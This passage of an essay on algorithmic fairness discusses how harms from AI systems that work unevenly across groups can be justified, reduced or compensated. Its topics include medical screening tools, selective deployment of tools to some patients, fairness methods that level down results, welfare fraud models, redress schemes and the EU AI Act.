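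Frick accepts that his view must be combined with other principles. On its own, it would favour rescuing one trapped miner over safety work that would save about 20 of 1,000 miners in future.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, which is chance in the world itself rather than just a lack of information. This could matter a great deal for software, because many programs always give the same answer for the same scan. Once the scan exists, it is settled whether the program will miss the disease. The 40% risk then reflects only the hospital's lack of information, and would be no reason to discount the complaints of the patients the tool will miss.

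In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen would count both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. On this view, even the 120 patients in B whose disease is found by version 2 would have a complaint, though a weaker one than the 80 whose disease it misses.

### Justifying a risk to the person who bears it

In standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits are greater than the total risks. Hansson, who starts from a right that people have against each other, objects that this can treat one person very unfairly. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas outside would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying, so about ten of them would die. Sending in the repairman carries the lower total risk, but Hansson thinks a rational person could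 refuse to send him in.

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override it. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that pass her. But people also exchange risks. One person lives near a factory whose products she never buys, and buys products from another factory that pollutes somebody else's air. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. The system must be equitable because an unfair one could give one class almost all the benefits and still leave the class that does the dangerous work slightly better off than it would be outside society.

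On this view, the hospital has to justify version 2 to each patient in B, and it can't do so by pointing to the gains for patients in A. It might be able to tell these patients that it also uses a tool for another disease that works better for their group, so that they gain from its use of AI as a whole. Supporters of the Kaldor-Hicks test similarly argue that winners and losers change places over many decisions, so that everyone gains in the end.

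But the same groups may lose each time, because developers of medical AI tend to work with records from patients whom medicine already serves well. Step 1 of the argument is that society is already biased. If this means that B's patients already get less than their share from other institutions, the hospital will find it harder to show that the wider system treats them fairly.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't define a fair share, so a hospital and its patients could both accept the rule and still disagree about version 2. A single hospital would also find the rule hard to apply, because it can't assess every risk and benefit in a patient's life. But it could at least check whether its own tools keep failing the same people.

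### People hidden inside an unchanged rate

Version 1 of the tool misses 60 patients in B, the same number as the doctors do, but it may still raise these problems. The patients it misses could be the same ones the doctors would miss, or completely different people.

Suppose the tool is no more likely to miss a patient whom the doctors would miss than one they would find. The changes would then be as follows:

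| Group and tool | Missed by both doctors and tool | Newly missed | Newly found | Change in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, version 1 or 2 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 100 fewer |
| B, version 1 | 18 | 42 | 42 | None |
| B, version 2 | 24 | 56 | 36 | 20 more |

Version 1 would newly harm 42 people in B, although the group's miss rate would not change. Even in A, which clearly gains, the tool would miss 80 people whom the doctors would have found. The real numbers would probably be smaller, because some cases are hard for both doctors and software.

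Hansson shows why such people are difficult to identify. In one of his examples, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them get the disease, but about ten of those would have got it anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. In another, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. This harms the same number of people, but nobody can distinguish the increase from chance.

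A loss to a small minority can be hard to detect. If a hospital had only 50 cases in B, version 2 would raise the number of misses from 15 to 20. In a comparison of two sets of 50 patients, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten.

A utilitarian would say these exchanges don't matter if the total is the same. On the *ex ante* view, nobody in B has a complaint about version 1, since every patient's risk is still 30%. On the *ex post* view, the 42 newly missed patients have a complaint, but so would the 42 newly found patients if the hospital kept its doctors.

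The newly missed patients can't reasonably demand that the hospital never make a change that harms anyone, since replacing one doctor with another would also change which patients it misses. But these patients do weaken the claim that version 1 leaves B as it was. The hospital could protect them by having its doctors examine every scan too, and following up with every patient whom either the doctors or the tool flagged. With the figures above, it would then miss only 20 cases in A and 18 in B. This would take more of the doctors' time and produce more false positives, but it would show how often the tool and the doctors miss the same people.

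### Predicted benefits and observed harms

All these calculations assume that the 100 extra patients in A are as certain as the 20 in B. McQuillan (2023) argues in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* that AI's "social benefits are still speculative, but the harms have been empirically demonstrated." He thinks critics shouldn't feel obliged to mention AI's potential for good whenever they describe its harms.

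His objection matters most when a system is justified by adding up gains and losses across groups. If version 2 is certain to miss 20 more people in B, a utilitarian would prefer it only if it finds more than 20 extra people in A. It could therefore fall well short of the predicted 100 and still be preferred. A prioritarian who counts a miss in B three times as heavily would require more than 60. Amsterdam's welfare model, which lost most of its apparent advantage in the pilot, shows how far results can fall short of a prediction.

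However, McQuillan's statement is too broad as a claim about AI in general, because some benefits are now measured as well as predicted. One example is the advantage of the Department for Work and Pensions' model over random checks. A randomised trial of bail guidelines in Philadelphia measured a benefit as early as the 1980s, though the guidelines were much simpler than modern AI.

Institutions can also measure benefits more carefully than harms. British police chiefs had figures for possible matches but not for people questioned after wrong matches, and the department had no count of honest claimants wrongly refused. In both cases, adding up only the recorded gains and losses would have made the system look better than it was.

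## Should a system be withheld because it works well only for some?

Suppose the hospital uses version 2 of the screening tool only for group A and leaves group B to its doctors. The hospital would miss 100 cases in A instead of 200, and would still miss 60 in B. The argument is strongest here because nobody's risk goes up. But the gap between the groups' miss rates would grow from 10 percentage points to 20. Withholding the tool would prevent this, but the hospital would then miss 100 more cases in A and find no more in B.

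### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off while helping nobody. Parfit used the idea to criticise telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, removing inequality is always an improvement in at least one way, so it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though blind people would gain nothing, a conclusion many people find absurd.

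Most egalitarians reply that they value other things too. The philosopher Larry Temkin, quoted in a hostile Mises Wire commentary, would not blind everyone, because "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Egalitarians therefore need not recommend levelling down, but Parfit's complaint was that there is nothing good about it. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin replies that the objection rests on a person-affecting view, roughly that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. He disputes this view. For example, many people would think it bad if a murderer lived more happily than a saint, even if the murderer's happiness made nobody worse off.

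Other egalitarians don't claim that inequality is bad in itself. Some object to it only when it results from injustice. They can say that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the others' level, but not to have the others brought down. Others object to its effects, such as stigma and arrogance, so they would support levelling down only if it reduced those effects.

Only the telic view gives the hospital a reason to withhold the tool from A that doesn't depend on the consequences, and Temkin would still weigh that reason against 100 missed cases. The other views may give B's patients a strong claim to a better tool, but the hospital can't meet that claim by taking A's tool away.

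Withholding a system can also harm the people the decision is meant to protect. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes hypothetical software that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. Members of a disadvantaged minority make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists after screening. Discrimination has left many of them in insecure work, and they can't afford time off to attend screening. The software wouldn't change attendance, but it would find more cases among those who attend. The gap might widen because more of the majority attend, but withholding the software would harm the minority patients who do.

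### How fairness methods level down

Developers can level down without intending to. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) found that many methods for equalising results between groups work partly by worsening them for the better-served group. Most fairness measures require two rates to match but don't specify what those rates should be. For example, a tool that found no cancers would satisfy a rule requiring it to find the same share of cancers in each group. Developers therefore look for the most accurate model that satisfies the measure, which often leads to levelling down.

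Version 1 of the screening tool finds 90% of cases in A and 70% in B. Suppose developers want it to find the same share in both. They can find more cases in B by flagging patients at a lower risk score, but each extra case comes with more false positives than the last. The false positives in this table are hypothetical.

| Correction | Missed in A | Missed in B | Change in false positives | Change in total errors |
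|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups at 80% | 200 | 40 | 60 fewer | 20 more |
| Both groups at 90% | 100 | 20 | 150 more | 110 more |

Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false positive as one error each. A method that optimizes for accuracy will therefore detect 80% of cancers in both groups, although this misses twice as many cancers as detecting 90% in both. The 100 extra misses in A do not help B, because the 20 extra cases found in B come from changing B's own cutoff.

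Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the software narrowed the gap between two groups by improving results for one and worsening them for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which, with most fairness methods, the average share of cases found fell in every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups.

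Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, in which developers choose a minimum rate that every group must reach and then look for the most accurate model that meets it. Worsening A's results then no longer helps to meet the requirement. With a minimum of 80%, the tool in the example would still find 90% of cases in A. It would find 20 more cases in B, but also produce 30 more false positives. Using census records, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's rate without lowering the men's. They tested the method on the same records they had used for training, so the result shows that levelling up is possible but not how well it works for new people.

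Levelling up usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and in medicine it leads to more needless procedures. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, give the example of a bowel cancer test that does not use AI. The test measures blood in a stool sample, and a result above a threshold leads to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. At the same threshold, the test finds a smaller share of women's cancers than of men's. Sweden therefore uses a threshold of 40 micrograms per gram for women and 80 for men, whereas England used 120 for everybody when the article was published. Sweden's approach has made detection more equal, but more colonoscopies find nothing.

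They would level up an AI tool in the same way if three conditions hold: the tool misses too many cases in one group, a false positive leads only to a low-risk check, and a person reviews the results. Cancer screening fits these conditions much better than police face matching, where a false positive can lead to an arrest. Levelling up also requires enough data about a group to choose its threshold, and some groups have hardly any.

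### Comparing a tool with the care patients get

Whether a poor tool harms patients depends on what they would get without it. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, argued in a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Compared with What?*, that medical AI should be measured against the care patients actually get, which is often far from ideal.

Suppose doctors in a poor district find 80% of skin cancers in the patients they see, but only half of the people with skin cancer get an appointment in time, so the doctors find 40% of the district's skin cancers. An app that everyone can use and that finds 60% is worse than seeing a doctor but better than the care the district has now.

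Kohane's comparison can therefore support giving a tool to a group even though it works less well for them, because people who struggle to see a doctor may have more to gain. NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* on the use of AI for skin cancer in England includes a comment that delayed diagnoses disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. Comparing the AI with a dermatologist these patients would wait months to see would understate what they could gain.

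But Kohane's comparison uses the status quo as its baseline, so it leaves out alternatives such as hiring more doctors. It also doesn't support using a tool that leaves some patients worse off than they are with their present care.

### Releasing a tool only to some patients

In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) argue that when an AI tool works well only for some groups, it is sometimes better to release it only to those groups while developers urgently collect data on the rest. They call this selective deployment. Delaying the tool until it works for everybody would deny it to patients it would already help, and releasing it to everybody would harm the others. Vandersluis also works for GSK.ai, part of the drug company GSK.

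Their easier example is a program from the University of Cambridge that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare with different treatments. Its developers used records from almost a million women and left men out. Only about one man gets breast cancer for every hundred women who do, and because of hormonal differences, women's results don't reliably predict men's. If the program had covered men, it could have given them bad advice. Waiting for enough male records would have denied women a useful program without helping any men.

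Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a harder case. In the United States, about one dark-skinned patient has it for every 30 light-skinned patients who do, so records of dark-skinned patients are scarce here too. But racism in medicine has also reduced dark-skinned patients' access to care and their trust in research. In 2021 Google released DermAssist, an app that assesses photographs of skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model showed the darkest of six skin types, and only one of the 4,146 samples used to check it did. Vandersluis and Savulescu don't know whether the app harmed anyone, but they ask what Google should have done if it helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones.

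They would release the melanoma tool only to light-skinned patients. They accept that dark-skinned patients deserve priority because they are worse off, but not so much priority that others must go without a large benefit. They also distinguish this from turning dark-skinned people away from an emergency room. A hospital could end that exclusion by changing its policy, but nobody can make the tool reliable for dark-skinned patients without data.

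This distinction is convincing for the Cambridge program but less so for Google, which Vandersluis and Savulescu note was worth $1.5 trillion and could presumably have paid for more data. The rarity of melanoma also can't fully explain the 46 samples, because the model covered 26 skin conditions. The benefit to light-skinned patients has to be real too, and Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that in this case it is "postulated, but not proven".

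They would use selective deployment to exclude a group only when a tool does that group more harm than good, not merely because it works less well for them. If DermAssist gave dark-skinned patients more false positives but also got more of those patients treated in time, they would release it to everybody and tell each group how accurate it is.

### Knowing whom a tool fails

A hospital can't tell which patients to exclude unless it knows how well a tool works for each group, and researchers often don't check. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of software for surgical decisions reported any analysis of equity. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) also found that researchers seldom made equity a main concern, and warns that missing results are not evidence of either equal performance or harm.

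Researchers who do check for differences between groups often find them. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that SCORE2, a European program for predicting heart disease, works less well in the Netherlands for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) cites evidence that image-reading software can miss disease more often in medically underserved groups. Abdulrahman and Trengove describe a different kind of error, in which a commercial mammogram program wrongly flagged Black patients more often. They suggest that this could be a form of levelling up if the program had previously been missing Black patients' cancers, but flagging more patients helps only if the program also finds more cancers.

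Some image-reading programs miss disease especially often in Black women, and checking accuracy separately by race and by sex might not reveal this. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider using software to spot patients who differ from those in the training data, but note doubts about its reliability. They would delay a tool for everyone where a hospital can't identify the patients the tool would harm. Most of the surgical studies reported no results by group, so this requirement could rule out selective deployment for many tools.

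Identifying a group does not by itself justify excluding it. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalization* that excluding people by social category rather than biological difference could continue an old injustice. Skin colour affects what a camera records, so it is a better reason for caution about a photograph than a patient's ethnicity would be about a blood test.

### The British compromise on skin cancer

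England's health service has found a compromise between using a tool for everyone and excluding some patients. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows hospitals to use DERM, a program that assesses pictures of suspicious skin lesions, while its maker gathers more evidence. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, this period lasts three years.

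In its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), NICE judged that DERM was probably accurate for people with black or brown skin, but only about 3% of the data came from them. Daly, who runs Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, explains in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that NICE recommends that a dermatologist also review patients with the two darkest skin types after DERM has assessed them. These patients get the specialist's judgement and also contribute to the evidence about the program, which they could not do if hospitals excluded them. The extra review takes specialists' time, but few patients need it.

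The weak point is that the evidence may be hard to gather. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026) calls for more information on DERM's accuracy for people with black or brown skin. But Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that only 0.5% of British skin cancers are diagnosed in Black and Asian patients. A study of 10,000 cancers would therefore include about 50 from these groups. If DERM misses 5% of cancers in white patients and 10% in Black and Asian patients, it would miss about five of the 50. But even if it missed only 5% in every group, chance would produce five or more misses about one time in ten. Three years may not be long enough to tell whether the rates differ, and Skin Analytics adds that individual hospitals don't have to help gather evidence.

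### When temporary exclusion becomes permanent

Vandersluis and Savulescu describe selective deployment as a short-term measure, but they accept that some groups may be too small for developers ever to build a reliable tool for them. Setting a deadline would not give developers the data they lack for these groups. Even plentiful data may not be enough, because a tool can work worse for one group if measurements are noisier or the disease is harder to predict in that group, as Eike Petersen and colleagues point out in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

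Permanently excluded patients would depend on doctors, and Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025) argues in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* that those doctors may lose their skill. If software diagnoses nearly everyone else, doctors will see fewer cases and trainees will get less practice. Patients with rare diseases could then get worse care than they do now, even though nobody ever used the software on them. In that case, selective deployment would not meet its own requirement that nobody be made worse off.

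A health service could reduce this risk by paying for specialist centres where doctors keep seeing enough patients to stay skilled. Guaranteeing excluded patients care as good as everyone else's would be harder. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* discusses a commentary in which Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Ranji urges caution about this prediction. If it comes true, excluded patients could keep today's standard of care and still fall further behind. Withholding AI from other patients wouldn't help them, so their best claim would be to more spending on their own care.

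### Keeping up the pressure for better data

A company that can sell a tool for the majority has less reason to pay for data on everyone else. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede this. They want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for excluding some people, and that the company carries out its plan to end the exclusion on time.

Withholding the tool from everyone would apply more pressure. Mittelstadt and colleagues reject most levelling down but accept that it can sometimes work as a temporary protest. They cite Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could similarly withhold a tool until it worked acceptably for every group. The delay would matter most to a company whose main customers belong to the group the tool serves well.

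In the screening example, however, creating this pressure by withholding the tool would add 100 missed cases in A each year, while each year that version 3 arrived sooner would prevent only ten in B. Withholding the tool for one year would prevent as many missed cases as it caused only if it brought version 3 forward by ten years. Even if a missed case in B counted five times as much as one in A, it would have to bring version 3 forward by two years.

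A deadline has a similar problem. If the company misses it and the regulator withdraws the tool, patients in A suffer for the company's failure. If the regulator never withdraws the tool, the company can ignore the deadline. The regulator could avoid this by putting the company's money at risk instead of the care of patients in A. For example, it could make the company pay for data collection in advance, or hold back part of its fee until it delivers the data. This would answer the objection about incentives wherever the missing data can be collected.

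### When treatment is scarce

A tool used only for A can still affect B if the groups compete for the same treatment. Without the tool, the doctors find 800 cases in A and 140 in B, or 940 in total. With it, the hospital would find 900 in A and still 140 in B, or 1,040. If it can treat only 940 people promptly and every patient has the same chance of being among them, about 13 of B's patients will have to wait, although the hospital found as many of them as before. The hospital would then have to weigh A's gains against B's losses.

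The hospital could prevent this by adding enough treatment places for the extra patients or by guaranteeing that B's patients wait no longer than before. The program can also help the patients it serves less well. NHS England hopes that DERM will free dermatologists' time, which a hospital could spend on those patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality may require taking away an advantage when people compete for limited resources. A more accurate diagnosis for one patient doesn't make another patient's diagnosis less accurate, but a job or university place given to one person is no longer available to others. If an employer used a program that recognised talent only in men, women would lose jobs even if recruiters judged them as before. The case for selective deployment in medicine therefore gives little support to using it in hiring.

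### What exclusion tells patients

If an app turns away people with dark skin, they may take this as a sign that their health matters less. Vandersluis and Savulescu want developers to explain why they have excluded a group and when they expect to include it. An explanation is better than silence, but if a company says it had too little data on a group when it could have collected more, it may only confirm that impression.

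Withholding a tool from everyone can also send an insulting message. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it was ordered to desegregate them. This left Black and white residents equally without pools, but it also showed that the city would rather have no pools than let them swim together. The message depends on why an institution withholds something and what it does next.

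Prompt specialist appointments at no extra cost, or a data collection programme that is already funded, would be better evidence of concern for the excluded patients than an apology. For men with breast cancer, these measures may be enough. Dark-skinned patients could still object that medicine lacks data on them partly because it treated them unjustly, and that they must now wait as a result. On Hellman's account of compounding injustice, a developer that turns them away for lack of data is acting on an effect of that injustice. Better care during the wait would reduce the harm but would not remove this objection, so developers have an extra reason to keep the wait short.

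## Who bears the harm that remains, and what are they owed?

Patients can at least find out that a hospital has excluded them from a tool. Most residual harm is harder to see because it falls on people whom an institution assesses incorrectly. The harm that false positives do to a group depends on how often the institution checks people in that group, how often those checks are wrong, and how much each mistake harms the person.

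Suppose a benefits office uses a program to look for fraud and stops payments on any claim the program flags. In group X, most people have savings and know how to appeal. An error costs them £10 a week in bank charges and takes two weeks to reverse. In group Y, few people have savings. An error costs people in this group £20 a week in late-rent charges and loan interest, and takes four weeks to reverse.

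| | Group X | Group Y | Y compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a year per 1,000 people | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Share of checks that wrongly stop a payment | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Payments wrongly stopped | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| Cost of each error to the claimant | £20 | £80 | 4 times |
| Total cost per 1,000 people | £100 | £1,600 | 16 times |

An audit of error rates would show only that checks on Y go wrong twice as often. Halving Y's error rate would cut its total to £800, but so would reversing errors in two weeks instead of four. An office that can't improve its program can therefore still halve the harm to Y, so the residual harm doesn't depend only on the software. In the British welfare case, the department published figures on the first two factors, but on the third it had little more than a median delay.

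Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose judging deployed language models by the value they deliver minus the expected cost of their failures. They leave out harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as a severe clinical error, and instead cap how likely these may be, regardless of the benefit. If police treated wrongful arrest as a harm of this kind, they couldn't justify exceeding the cap by pointing to extra leads. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, and a cap on the average rate could allow a much higher rate in one group.

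### Harm that builds up across many decisions

Reviewers who look at one system at a time will also miss harm that accumulates. Suppose ten institutions each use a program that wrongly flags 5% of people in group X and 10% in group Y, and the errors are independent. Someone in X has about a 9% chance of being wrongly flagged at least twice, and someone in Y has about a 26% chance. People in Y are therefore about three times as likely to be harmed repeatedly, though each institution sees only a twofold gap. If the programs are similar, fewer people are wrongly flagged, but every institution may flag the same ones.

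The philosopher Alex John London thinks ethical oversight modelled on medical research has this blind spot. In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), he discusses the Belmont Report of 1979, whose principles underlie American rules for research on people. Review committees ask whether researchers treat the participants in a particular study properly, and many proposed frameworks for AI follow the same model. But a dozen trials can each have a reasonable balance of risk and benefit and still, together, expose participants to risks that better coordination would have avoided. Together they can also favour the health needs of people who are already well served. Similarly, injustice in housing can worsen children's results at school even if every school follows its own rules fairly.

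London concludes that the duty to correct such patterns can't fall only on whoever caused each part. When a new technology puts people out of work, for example, society's institutions, and not just the inventor, owe them help in finding new jobs. London wants governments and others to use incentives to steer developers towards people the market neglects. But a company that profits from a biased system could cite this shared responsibility as a reason for taxpayers to pay for the harm.

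### People who were not using the system

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether the people who choose a system are the ones it harms. It examines 499 incidents from two public databases involving generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound or video. Two of the researchers classified the reports by hand, recording up to two harmed parties and two kinds of harm for each, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case.

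Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not chosen to interact with the system. The most common harms were to autonomy, largely through impersonation, and all but one of these fell on someone other than the user. Fraudsters faked the voices or faces of executives to steal from companies, and other users made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents. Some of the rest involved carelessness, such as presenting AI-invented information in court without checking it.

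Li and colleagues conclude that the benefits go mostly to users, while people who aren't using the system bear many of the gravest harms. They counted harms but not benefits, so their claim about who benefits is a plausible inference. Their count of harms is also limited, because sensational cases such as deepfakes are more likely to reach a database. Both databases record single events, so they miss slow harms such as dependence on chatbots, which may fall mainly on users. In an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, Velázquez and colleagues found instead that the great majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but the methods also differed, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

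Nobody defends fraud on the grounds that it benefits the fraudster, so the study is weak evidence about hiring programs or screening tools. But it identifies a problem that fraud shares with these tools, which is that people have less reason to be careful when others bear the risk. A police officer who runs a face search, for example, won't be the one wrongly matched. Li and colleagues therefore expect developers to protect outsiders only if an outside body rewards or compels them.

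### Notice and appeal

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI: stopping it, correcting it so that the victim is back where she was, compensating her, and preventing it from happening again. For any of these to happen, someone must first recognise that harm has occurred. The response must also be feasible, and whoever could provide it must agree or be forced to.

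Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask an organisation that uses an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The decision must affect her significantly, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues that people can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the Austrian ministry's website, adds that people often need an explanation before they can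 claim compensation.

A deployer can explain a decision without having to change it, and the explanation can be accurate without revealing that the decision was unfair. Suppose a bank tells a woman that a gap in her employment lowered her score. She can't tell whether the program treats men with the same gap more leniently without seeing other people's results. A patient whose disease a tool has missed is in a worse position, because she has been told she is healthy and has no reason to ask for an explanation. To reveal these harms, institutions would have to publish error rates by group as well as explain individual decisions.

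Appeals can even widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose the benefits office now reverses an error only if the claimant appeals, and 80% of the people it wrongs in X appeal but only 20% in Y. Appeals would reduce X's uncorrected errors from five to one and Y's from 20 to 16. Y would then have 16 times as many as X instead of four times. The office could avoid this by rechecking a random sample of stopped payments and reviewing every similar case when one appeal exposes a fault in the program.

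### Correction

Finding a fault is harder when several companies supply parts of a system. In a hypothetical case from Hopkins and colleagues, a hospital uses one company's software to turn doctors' speech into notes. Another company's program uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A third company runs the records platform that connects the two. The speech company then releases an update that works better overall but worse on a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. Errors enter the records, the sepsis program misjudges some patients' risk, and doctors are slower to respond to patients in danger.

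The speech company may not know that it has harmed anyone, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists. The hospital could stop using the sepsis program, but a rival program that read the same notes might fail in the same way. A single supplier of all the products could trace the fault more easily. But it could also blame how the hospital set them up, and the hospital might have to give up the whole package to get rid of one bad part. The records company is well placed to notice the problem when it can see both the updates and their effects, but it mainly wants to avoid liability.

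Hopkins and colleagues suggest testing and disclosing updates across the whole chain. This could catch the fault before it reached patients if the tests gave separate results for each group of doctors.

Correcting a program doesn't repair the harm it has already done. The maker of the American health-care program that underestimated Black patients' needs tried a better prediction target, which could help future patients but not those who had already missed out on extra care. To help them, hospitals would have to review old scores and offer the care now. That is possible for a patient who is still ill, but an employer can seldom give a wrongly rejected applicant a job that someone else has been doing for two years.

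### Compensation from those who benefit

When repair is impossible, the victim may be owed money. In the sepsis case, Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the hospital might get a discount from its supplier, and that patients could sue. Lawsuits work best for large organisations with large losses. The airline Delta sued the security company CrowdStrike for hundreds of millions of dollars after a faulty software update grounded flights in 2024. Someone who has lost £80 to a wrongly stopped payment is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

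A claimant also has to show that the system caused her loss. If version 2 of the screening tool misses the disease in a patient from group B, she can't easily show that the doctors would have found it.

A fund could avoid this problem by paying everyone whose disease the tool misses. At £10,000 a missed case, as before, paying all 80 in B would cost £800,000, less than the £1 million gain to A. In practice, the money would have to come from the hospital or the tool's maker, which could add it to the price of screening. But patients missed in A would have a similar claim, and paying all 100 of them as well would raise the total to £1.8 million, more than the tool's gain to A. A fund for B alone would need a justification, such as that the tool raised B's risk and lowered A's.

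The United States has run a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax on vaccine doses pays for it, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. For certain injuries that appear within a set time of vaccination, the fund presumes that the vaccine was the cause. An AI fund could similarly presume that a tool with a known fault caused a particular kind of error.

A compensation fund would work only for harms that victims eventually notice. A missed cancer usually comes to light, but a rejected applicant may never learn that she was the best candidate. A fund could also allow discrimination to continue, because a rich company might prefer paying to fixing its program. If an employer's program rejects women because of their sex, paying them afterwards doesn't make that treatment just. Compensation is therefore a better answer to errors that nobody can yet avoid than to errors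 that someone has chosen not to fix.

### A say in the decision

The people who will bear a system's errors could also have a say before an institution starts using it. They may know about harms that its developers overlook, such as what a month without benefits does to a family in debt. Their consent would weaken the objection that others imposed the risk on them for their own gain.

The council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam opposed the city's fraud model, but the city went ahead with the pilot. Consultation let the council object but gave it no power to prevent the harm.

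A veto would give such a council real power, but it would create other problems. Representatives of group B could block version 2 of the screening tool, leaving 100 patients in A undiagnosed. They could also reject version 1 in the hope of getting version 3 sooner, even though B's miss rate would be no higher in the meantime. A few representatives may also not speak for everyone in B, particularly people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. A veto would be harder to defend than a power to delay a system until its owners have published its error rates for each group and said how they will treat the people it fails. The power to delay would still depend on representatives having the time and technical help to understand what they were reading.

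### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. Providers must eliminate or reduce these risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those they can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. The risk that remains, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

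The duty to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible counts against the argument, because a provider can't meet that duty by showing that people used to be more biased. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The benefits office's program might comply even though its errors do the most harm to people without savings, because the provider doesn't control their savings or how fast the office handles appeals.

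The article also doesn't name who judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider runs the risk management process, so it makes the first judgement, and for most of the listed uses it also assesses its own compliance with the Act. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the standard as one familiar from safety engineering, under which providers must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. He notes that the Act sets no numerical limit on bias and leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to work out what is acceptable. On his reading, benefits count in deciding when a provider may stop reducing a risk, and the provider usually estimates those benefits itself.

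Article 27, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, puts a separate duty on some deployers: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs. This assessment could reveal harms that a provider can't see, but an ordinary company that uses AI to choose among job applicants doesn't have to make one. Deployers that do must send the results to a market surveillance authority, but they don't need its approval, and the article sets no level of harm at which they must stop.

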